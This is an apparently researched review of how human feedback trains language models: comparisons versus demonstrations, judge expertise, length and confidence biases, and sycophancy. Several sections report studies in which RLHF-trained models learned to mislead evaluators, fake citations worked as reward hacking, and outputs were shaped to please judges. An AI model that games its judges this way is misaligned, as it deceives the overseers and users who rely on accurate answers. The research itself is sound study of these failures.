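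Across ten simulated driving and robot tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, except on a swimming task, where demonstrations did. Reward models trained on demonstrations agreed less closely with the true reward but could still train good behavior. In a humanoid robot task, programs came close to expert performance even though their reward models matched the true reward poorly.

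A program generated all the feedback, 10,000 items of each kind. People would usually take much longer to record 10,000 expert demonstrations than to make 10,000 comparisons, so the experiment can't show which is the better use of their time. The researchers also used a formula to add noise, but real people may be much noisier with some kinds of feedback than with others.

Combining all six kinds of feedback didn't reliably help. When the researchers averaged the six reward models, the result matched the best single kind on one running task but was middling or worse on a walking task. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, found a similarly mixed pattern with simulated feedback. They used less of each kind when combining several, so that mixtures wouldn't win just by having more data. Demonstrations alone did best on two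 of four tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on one, and a mixture that also included examples of bad behavior on the other.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, in their model, collecting demonstrations before comparisons provides at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a system can choose better pairs to compare if it already has a rough estimate of what the person wants. The proof assumes that the system receives the same demonstrations either way, so it doesn't show that demonstrations are worth collecting from someone with a low β, whose time might be better spent on comparisons from the start.

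Demonstrations can remain useful after developers have collected comparisons. Brown and colleagues' method treats each good demonstration as better than anything the program has done so far, and trains on both kinds of data throughout. On all four tasks, it beat the usual sequence of training on demonstrations and then on comparisons. It also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the usual sequence ignored, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra information.

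## How a judge's expertise changes the result

Expertise can raise β, which measures how reliably a person picks options they value, because experts make fewer slips. It can also change what a person values. A lawyer reading a contract clause looks at what it commits the client to, while someone without legal training may mostly notice that it reads smoothly. Hiring more non-experts helps average out their random slips, but it doesn't correct a shared bias toward the wrong features.

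### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose each of five judges independently picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If five judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 such judges would be right 98% of the time. If the judges look at a misleading feature and are each right only 40% of the time, the accuracy of the vote falls to 32% with five judges and 2% with 101.

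Even when judges are right more often than not, correlated errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose the longer answer is better in two thirds of pairs, and each judge picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but they tend to be wrong about the same pairs. A majority of five is right 65% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 67%, the accuracy of always picking the longer answer, so one expert who is right 75% of the time would be more accurate than any number of these judges.

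### Specialists who disagree on the diagnosis but not the order

Experts who look at the right features can still seem to disagree if they draw the line between categories in different places. For retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, doctors check images of the retina for abnormally wide and twisted blood vessels and classify each image as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus". In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six specialists classify 34 images and also compare them in pairs. The specialists' classifications had an average weighted kappa (a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.27, but the severity rankings from their comparisons had an average correlation of 0.84.

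Part of that gap comes from using two different statistics. Suppose two specialists put 100 images in the same order, but one says the worst 20 have plus disease and the other says the worst 60 do. The correlation between their rankings is 1, while the kappa for their diagnoses is 0.29. A companion paper with the same main title, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), concludes that specialists disagree because they use different cutoffs. Averaging the six specialists' classifications also gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons, so the classifications contained much of the same information.

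The dividing lines can also move over time. Another paper in the series, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, compared two groups of experts about a decade apart. Their severity rankings correlated at 0.94, but the later group diagnosed the disease at milder stages.

Specialist knowledge made little difference to how graders ranked the images. On a larger set of 100 images, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues also used non-expert graders, including two who weren't physicians. Rankings from expert and non-expert graders correlated at 0.97 on average. The non-experts may have done so well because anyone can see the vessels.

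### Judges who had never studied calculus

Mathematical understanding is harder to recognize. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) asked first-year mathematics students to explain the properties of an unusual function, such as where it is continuous. Three groups compared 168 of the answers in pairs, choosing the one that showed better conceptual understanding: experts (lecturers and mathematics postgraduates), the students themselves, and nine novices (social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus). The researchers split the experts and the students into halves, and used 1,217 comparisons from each half and 1,217 from the novices.

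Scores from the two halves of the expert group correlated at 0.86. The experts' scores correlated at 0.77 with the students' and at 0.64 with the novices'. Yet the novices had the highest scale separation reliability of any group, at 0.97, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the two halves of the expert group. The website chose pairs adaptively, which inflates this statistic, so 0.97 is probably too high. But a researcher who saw only the reliabilities would have trusted the novices most, even though their scores agreed least with the experts'.

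In interviews, the experts cited both the mathematics and the presentation to explain their choices, while the novices mentioned only presentation. The correlation of 0.64 between the two groups' scores is still surprisingly high, given that the novices couldn't follow the answers. Length explains some of the correlation. The size of the scanned file, a crude measure of length, correlated at 0.45 with both groups' scores. If the two sets of scores had only length in common, they would correlate at only about 0.2 (0.45 × 0.45). Other visible features, perhaps layout and diagrams, must also have correlated with understanding. Novices can judge fairly well when such features are a good guide to quality, but adding more novices wouldn't make up for their not knowing calculus.

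### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation gives a sharper contrast, although the largest study used ratings and error marking, not comparisons. In WMT's 2020 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation, crowd workers rated a professional human translation lowest of nine. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in ten translations. The two human translations, including the one the crowd had rated lowest, came first. The crowd's ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the professionals'. But the crowd workers also judged each translation against an English reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so expertise wasn't the only difference.

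Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, which is a fairer test.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| English to German, worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| Chinese to English, best human | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, best machine | 5.11 | 4.03 |
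| Chinese to English, worst machine | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The crowd workers gave nearly every translation about a 5. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain this, because it would have raised all the scores without closing the gaps between them. The researchers also think crowd workers are biased toward literal translations, because these workers ranked a deliberately free German translation by linguists below two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation.

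Expertise still mattered when judges only had to compare translations. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), two professional translators and three language technology researchers ranked one human and two machine translations of 299 Chinese sentences. All five knew both languages. Both groups put the weaker machine last, but only the professionals significantly preferred the human translation to the better machine, even though the researchers supplied more comparisons. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 among the researchers. With only five judges, individual differences could explain some of the gap between the groups.

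Experts also need enough material to use their expertise. In another of Läubli and colleagues' experiments, professional translators compared a machine translation with a human one for accuracy. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole documents, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

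Earlier studies had found that pooled judgments from crowd workers were good enough to evaluate translation systems. Läubli and colleagues point out that those systems were weaker. When one translation is garbled, almost anyone can pick the better one. As the obvious errors disappear, more of the remaining differences are ones that only a professional notices.

### Experts and crowd workers comparing chatbot answers

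For general chatbot answers, it is less clear that experts and crowd workers prefer different answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analyzed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs.

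Noise alone could produce the 9.2% figure. If every annotator independently picked the better answer 82% of the time and nobody called a tie, the two groups would still pick opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where each group agreed internally. The annotators were probably noisier than that, since the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of all pairs. So the 9.2% isn't good evidence that the experts were looking at different features, though they may have been.

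Switching from crowd workers to experts didn't change the ranking of the six models in the dataset. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of quality, the switch would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking. A reward model depends on individual labels more than a ranking does, because it learns from each pair.

### How often specialists agree about model outputs

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly had specialists judge model outputs in their own fields. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, covered 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers and nurses. Professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work by models and people, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an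 agreement. They agreed most often when judging the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a person's.

Doctors agree much more on narrow questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether a model had given in to a simulated patient. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct and how difficult the questions were. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians scored answers to a structured task and an open-ended one.

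Studies in law have used both ratings and pairwise comparisons. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts rated answers to exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10, while in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three annotators with legal training compared 500 pairs of model-written legal arguments.

| What the specialists judged | Format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gave in to a patient | Yes or no | Kappa 0.94 |
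| Whether a medical answer was correct | Category | Kappa 0.61 |
| How difficult a medical question was | Rating | Alpha 0.21 |
| Answers to a structured medical task | Rating | Correlation 0.76 |
| Answers to an open-ended medical task | Rating | Correlation 0.62 |
| Answers to law exam questions | Rating | Correlation 0.70, weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Legal arguments | Comparison | Alpha 0.62 |

The question judges are asked seems to matter at least as much as the format. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians who compared therapy answers agreed more on which was safer than on which was better overall. Detailed criteria may help too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, lists a Chinese benchmark with about 12,500 expert-written criteria, where the experts' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

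Some of these figures are less impressive than they seem. At least two of the three legal annotators chose the same option on 96% of pairs, but with only three options (A, B or a tie), random answers would have produced such a match on 78% of pairs.

Whether comparing would help specialists depends partly on how much they differ in severity. The law examiners probably did differ, because their weighted kappa was much lower than their correlation, which doesn't reflect differences in severity. Severity varied little in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether an answer to a medical question meets a specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, so comparisons would have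 had very little difference in severity to cancel out.

Better information might have helped more. The odds that physicians would disagree were about 2.5 times as high when a HealthBench question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect those odds. Similarly, the translators could tell human from machine translations only when they saw the whole document.

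### Lawyers, rubrics and length

*JudgmentBench* had the same 51 lawyers compare some outputs and score others with rubrics, so it directly tests the two formats with specialists. In 66.9% of comparisons, they picked the output that the researchers had designed to be better. Their rubric scores gave the intended better output the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The advantage of comparing was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

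Experienced judges may gain less from seeing a second answer because they already have a standard in mind. Jones and Wheadon's experiment fits this explanation, since pupils could compare answers but not rate them, while an expert could do both. But Zhao and colleagues found that experts in Chinese painting also agreed more when comparing, so expertise doesn't always remove the benefit.

The lawyers may also have relied on length. The better output was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so always choosing the longer output would have been far more accurate than the lawyers, who were right 70.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the worse output with a version longer than the better one, the lawyers' accuracy fell to 43.7%. If every lawyer independently had a 43.7% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of five would be right only 38% of the time. The longer versions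 may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of these choices weren't mistakes. Still, the lawyers' training clearly didn't make their choices independent of length.

### Does expertise matter more for demonstrations?

For technical work, comparisons probably have a larger advantage over demonstrations when the judges are less expert, but no study seems to have tested this directly. The closest example is Jones and Alcock's study, in which novices couldn't have answered the calculus question themselves, so the researchers had them practice by ranking other people's answers. The novices' demonstrations would have been useless, but their comparisons still correlated at 0.64 with the experts'. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations also support this, because demonstrations lost more of their information than comparisons did as people became less reliable.

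The difference may be smaller when most people can do the task, such as writing a short summary of a news story. A non-expert can write an acceptable summary, and might miss the same inaccuracy whether writing a summary or comparing two. Experience producing work may also improve a person's judgment, as it seemed to in Berg's experiment.

Experts' demonstrations also vary. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), clinicians wrote replies to the same patient messages. The average similarity between two clinicians' replies ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, where 1 is the closest possible match. A model trained on one clinician's replies would therefore learn different habits from a model trained on another's, though these differences aren't necessarily errors, since two good replies can differ.

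Each existing study lacks some of the data needed to test how expertise changes the result. *GDPval* and *JudgmentBench* had no non-expert judges. Jha had both experts and crowd workers but collected only comparisons from them, and Freitag and colleagues collected only ratings and error marks from both groups. A direct test would have experts and non-experts each write answers and compare answers to the same prompts, with an equal budget for each of the four sets of data. It would then train a model on each set. Such a test would be expensive. The tasks in *GDPval*'s public set take a professional about 9.5 hours on average, so even if each comparison takes more than an hour, one demonstration could cost as much as several comparisons.

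## When the judge cannot see the difference that matters

Comparing two answers can be hard because they are almost equally good, or because the judge can't see what makes one better. Adding judges helps in the first case but can make the result worse in the second.

Suppose a labeler compares two answers to a question about a medicine. If one is gibberish, the difference in quality is large and easy to see, and nearly everyone picks the other. If both are correct and one is slightly clearer, the difference is visible but small, and each choice is close to a coin toss. If one recommends ten times the safe dose and the labeler doesn't know the safe dose, the difference is large but the labeler can't see it. The labeler still has to choose, and may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more confident.

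Under Thurstone's model, adding judges has very different effects in these cases. Gaps in the table are in units of comparison noise. The last row assumes that the dangerous answer looks a quarter of a unit better than the safe one.

| Gap between the answers | One judge is right | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Large and visible (2 units) | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Small and visible (0.1 units) | 54% | 79% |
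| Hidden, and the worse answer looks better | 40% | 2% |

High agreement doesn't show that the gap is visible, so developers have to include some pairs for which they already know the right choice.

### Confident wording hides errors

A judge can also miss a gap because finding it takes more effort than they will put in. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some of the answers, they told the models to sound cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers who didn't see these instructions marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully.

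| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in eleven times as many assertive answers as the crowdworkers did, but in less than twice as many cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because the sample had only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

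The crowdworkers could have caught many of these errors, since the instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though its truth didn't depend on the question. Their general impression of the answer probably influenced their judgment of its facts.

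The crowdworkers in these experiments rated answers or marked errors rather than choosing between two answers. Pairwise comparison wouldn't remove the bias, though, because an assertive wrong answer would still look better than a hesitant correct one.

### Length and citations

Judges also often use length as a substitute for quality. Hosking's crowdworkers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were right less than half the time when the worse output was longer. Citations can mislead judges too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't distinguish an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced without checking, which takes a lot of work.

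AI judges also tend to favor length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), answers to medical questions ranked 1.31 places higher when they were twice as long, although some of the longer answers may have deserved it. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices on 419 pairs of long-form answers. In 248 of those pairs (59%), it picked the longer answer over a concise one people preferred.

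Judging by a substitute for quality works well as long as the two usually go together. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than chance. A judge who ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original data and 50% on the altered data.

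A labeler's accuracy on ordinary pairs can be misleading for the same reason. A better test includes many pairs in which the longer, more confident or more informative answer is wrong.

### Agreeing with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 human comparisons collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreement was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

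A preference for agreement can be correct, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of three collections of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma's team had also used. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
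|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People favored agreement only modestly in the first two collections and hardly at all in the third. The agreement was often appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, for example, the gap between "agreed more" and "agreed less" was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

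The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The gap in favor of the answer that agreed more was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge replies to their own messages, so they may hold the mistaken view themselves. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, which may have led the annotators to judge more critically.

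Using judges who don't share the user's view helps only if they know enough to recognize the mistake. Sharma and colleagues wrote messages stating 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other persuasively agreed with the user. The crowdworkers, who couldn't use the internet, usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

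The researchers defined each statement's difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an AI model, assigned to it being true. They acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Such statements would tend to be among the hardest, which could explain part of the decline.

Corrections seem to do much better when they explain the mistake. A reward model trained partly on human comparisons scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

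Users may not notice the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants placed more trust in models that agreed with them and rated those models as less biased.

### Evaluators who did worse than chance

Training can make outputs that look better than they are more common, because it rewards whatever convinces the judge. *A Long Way To Go* (2023), for example, found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with length and that training on those scores consistently produced longer outputs.

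Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after this kind of training. They took models that had learned from demonstrations and trained them further on reward models or, for programs, on a few simple tests that stood in for human approval. Thirty-five experienced readers saw a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

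| Task | Evaluators right before | Evaluators right after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% |

The 41.5% on the passage task is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the drop for programs, because evaluators spent slightly longer on them after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

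The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces such misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the passage. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly. With a newer model, full passages and some other changes, training on the general reward model raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%.

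*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of this critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many companies also have to shorten long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check it. That reasonably describes some labelers, but not those whose developer gives them the source and enough time. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it is unclear how well people would judge the corrected model's answers.

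### Giving the judge more to look at

Extra time and tools help only if they lead the judge to the error. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to review code written by ChatGPT. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than did language models that wrote comments on problems in the code.

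The researchers blame this mostly on the programmers' short reviews, then on their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then on the difficulty of the bugs. Also, running a program reveals a bug only if the test triggers it. In Wen's experiment, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

McAleese and colleagues also used critics to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that human raters had called flawless. Leike reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people in an earlier OpenAI experiment, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, found 50% more flaws when they were shown a model's critiques. The task wasn't hard for people, and Leike suggests that the labelers may not have been very careful.

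Supplying sources is another option. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters who weren't fact-checking specialists researched each sentence online and decided whether it was accurate. An AI system also judged each sentence by splitting it into separate claims, searching for evidence on each and giving a verdict with a confidence level.

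| Who judged the sentences | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

If each person had an independent 75% chance of being right about every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, which suggests that people tended to be wrong about the same sentences, as you would expect if some errors were hidden from most of them.

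On the 280 sentences, people without help were right 71.3% of the time, and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The 91.3% in the last row implies that people who saw the evidence were right about 85% of the time, though part of this improvement may come from practice. The evidence helped even though the AI's own verdicts were less accurate than those of people without help.

Splitting a task into parts makes each part easier to check, but it can hide errors, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* summary that mistook a request to dance for a marriage proposal. A team that splits up a long document still needs someone to check how the parts fit together.

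### Errors that assistance introduces

AI critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. A labeler who believes an invented bug is real may reject a correct program they would otherwise have chosen.

Having people edit the critiques reduced this problem. Programmers who started from a critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. Their reviews were also more thorough than those of programmers working without help. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. This suggests they helped mainly by removing bad comments, so a bug the critic missed is one they would probably miss too.

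People can also trust an AI assistant too much. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, the raters relied on it even when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations did better on sentences where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

As the raters gained practice, even showing them evidence stopped helping, and versions of the assistant that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A team that tests an assistant only once, with new labelers, may therefore keep using it after it has become useless or harmful. Occasionally giving some labelers the same items without assistance would reveal this.

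### Do demonstrations avoid the problem?

An expert who can solve a problem can demonstrate the solution without having to find the flaw in someone else's. A pharmacist who knows the right dose can write it down, and the model can learn from that answer even if no labeler would recognize it as correct. The developers still have to know whom to ask, because a demonstrator who believes one of the 266 misconceptions will put it in their answer.

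People who produce something may also know things about it that a judge would struggle to discover. McAleese and colleagues used this by asking programmers to insert bugs into code and describe them. Other programmers then compared critiques of the code, and they agreed with each other more when they could see the description of the bug. The description lets judges see a flaw they might otherwise miss, but someone has to create each bug.

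Labelers who lack expertise may miss the benefit of expert demonstrations. If pharmacists' demonstrations teach a model to recommend safer doses, labelers who don't know which doses are safe won't notice the improvement when they compare its answers with another model's. Experiments that use such labelers to judge whether training on demonstrations or comparisons produces the better model could therefore underestimate the value of demonstrations. This is a bigger problem in medicine or law than in summarizing short passages, where labelers can check the summary against the text.

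When a task is beyond the best available expert, neither demonstrations nor pairwise judgments work without help. Nobody can demonstrate a proof they can't find, and a person who can't follow a proof can't reliably tell whether it is better than another. Proofs written in Lean can be checked automatically, but most tasks have no comparable checker.

Researchers don't know how well AI assistance would work at that level, because they need right answers to test it. Jain's team got theirs from careful human raters, and McAleese's team got theirs from programmers who had inserted the bugs or had already found them. An assistant that helps people find errors someone already knows about may not help them find errors that no person could have found or invented.

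## What is lost when a model is trained on rankings alone

A comparison records which of two answers is better, but not by how much. Training often has to trade small improvements against large ones, and comparisons alone don't show which are which. A model trained only on comparisons can therefore learn the wrong behavior even if the labelers never make a mistake.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with three strategies for answering questions. Strategy A is quick and works perfectly on the first two questions, but fails on the third. Strategy B is also quick, but works only on the third. With Strategy C, the model checks its work along the way, so its answers are always right but slightly tedious.

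| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C has the highest total value, although it never ranks first. A wins under the Borda count, shown in the last column, a voting rule that here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last.

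Standard preference training follows the Borda count too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. In the example, A beats each rival in two thirds of their comparisons, and C beats B in two thirds of theirs. The fitted latent qualities are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B, so reinforcement learning would push the model toward A.

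A different voting rule wouldn't solve this. If you change every 0.9 in the table to 0.1, the order of the strategies on each question stays the same, but C's total drops to 0.3 and A becomes the best choice. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can get both right.

The example depends on the model using one strategy for all three questions. A model that could tell the questions apart could learn from comparisons alone to use A for the first two and B for the third.

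### How large the loss can get

Zhao and colleagues' theorem extends the example to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons. For every such model and algorithm, there is an objective on which the trained model does worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of available strategies.

The theorem allows unlimited, error-free comparisons. It assumes that training changes only which existing strategy the model applies to each question. It also assumes that there are far more questions than strategies or internal categories, so the model can't treat every question individually.

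A simplified version of the proof, with 100 strategies, goes like this:

1. Divide the questions into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 ranks first on every question in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on.
2. Whatever the trained model does, it must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Say it is strategy 7.
3. Now suppose the choice of strategy matters only in group 7, where strategy 7 earns 1 and the others earn almost nothing. Elsewhere, every strategy earns about 0.01. The model then earns at most 0.019 per question on average, while always using strategy 7 would earn 0.109, nearly six times as much.

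The comparisons would have been the same if the choice had mattered only in group 3, so the algorithm could not distinguish the two cases. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that enough comparisons will eventually produce a nearly optimal model. This is a worst-case result, because the proof uses an objective chosen to make the algorithm fail. It doesn't show how much ordinary training loses, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has. Comparisons have clearly improved many models.

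### Does training penalize careful reasoning?

Zhao and colleagues think strategies like C are common in reasoning. A model that backtracks (rechecks a step and tries another) will often waste words on an easy problem but do better over many problems. They found that most of the backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, served no purpose on the problem at hand. They suggest that models can't predict when backtracking will help, so they have to learn it as a general habit.

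To test whether comparisons discourage backtracking, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and picked two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. The judge chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given InstructGPT's labeling instructions or a very short prompt.

The judge was a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. The researchers also left out every pair in which backtracking led to the right answer and the direct approach didn't. When both answers are right, preferring the shorter one is sensible. A fuller test would include the pairs where the direct approach failed, and check whether backtracking's wins on hard problems make up for its losses on easy ones.

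### Inferring strength from inconsistency

Real labelers are inconsistent, and under the Bradley–Terry formula their inconsistency shows how much better one answer is than the other. If labelers followed the formula with the values in the table, they would prefer A to C only 52% of the time on each of the first two questions, but C to A 71% of the time on the third. Over all three questions, C would beat A 55% of the time and B 63% of the time, so the Borda count would correctly pick C.

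Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO both find the best policy if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, data is unlimited, and both the reward model and the language model can represent the right solution. RLHF can fall short when the reward model is too limited, and DPO can fall short when the language model is.

More careful labelers could make the outcome worse. If a gap of a given size influenced labelers' choices twenty times as much, C would beat A only 41% of the time, and training would favor A again.

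Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on noise in people's choices to infer the size of the gap in quality between two responses. The noise has to depend on that gap in a consistent way, and developers have to know how. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives a good reason to doubt the first condition. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so a reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how often people would disagree.

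The exact formula for an answer's chance of winning also matters. Zhao and colleagues consider a version in which this chance is the answer's value divided by the sum of the two answers' values. Even with this noise to learn from, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to m.

### Adding a few scores

A small number of scores can make up for much of what comparisons leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory in which on the order of log² m scores keep the worst-case loss below a fixed factor, however many strategies, m, there are. When m grows from 100 to 10,000, √m grows tenfold but log² m grows only fourfold. The scores could flag especially bad answers or say how large a particular win was. In the three-question example, scoring C's answers would show whether they are worth 0.9 or 0.1.

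But the theorem assumes the scores are accurate, and in practice some people score more harshly than others and their scores contain extra noise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to collect and calibrate these scores is an open question.

The researchers also suggest having labelers call a tie unless one answer is much better. A and C would then tie on the first two questions, and C would come out ahead by winning the third. But this would discard small but real improvements, and they expect it to work only for a narrow set of problems.

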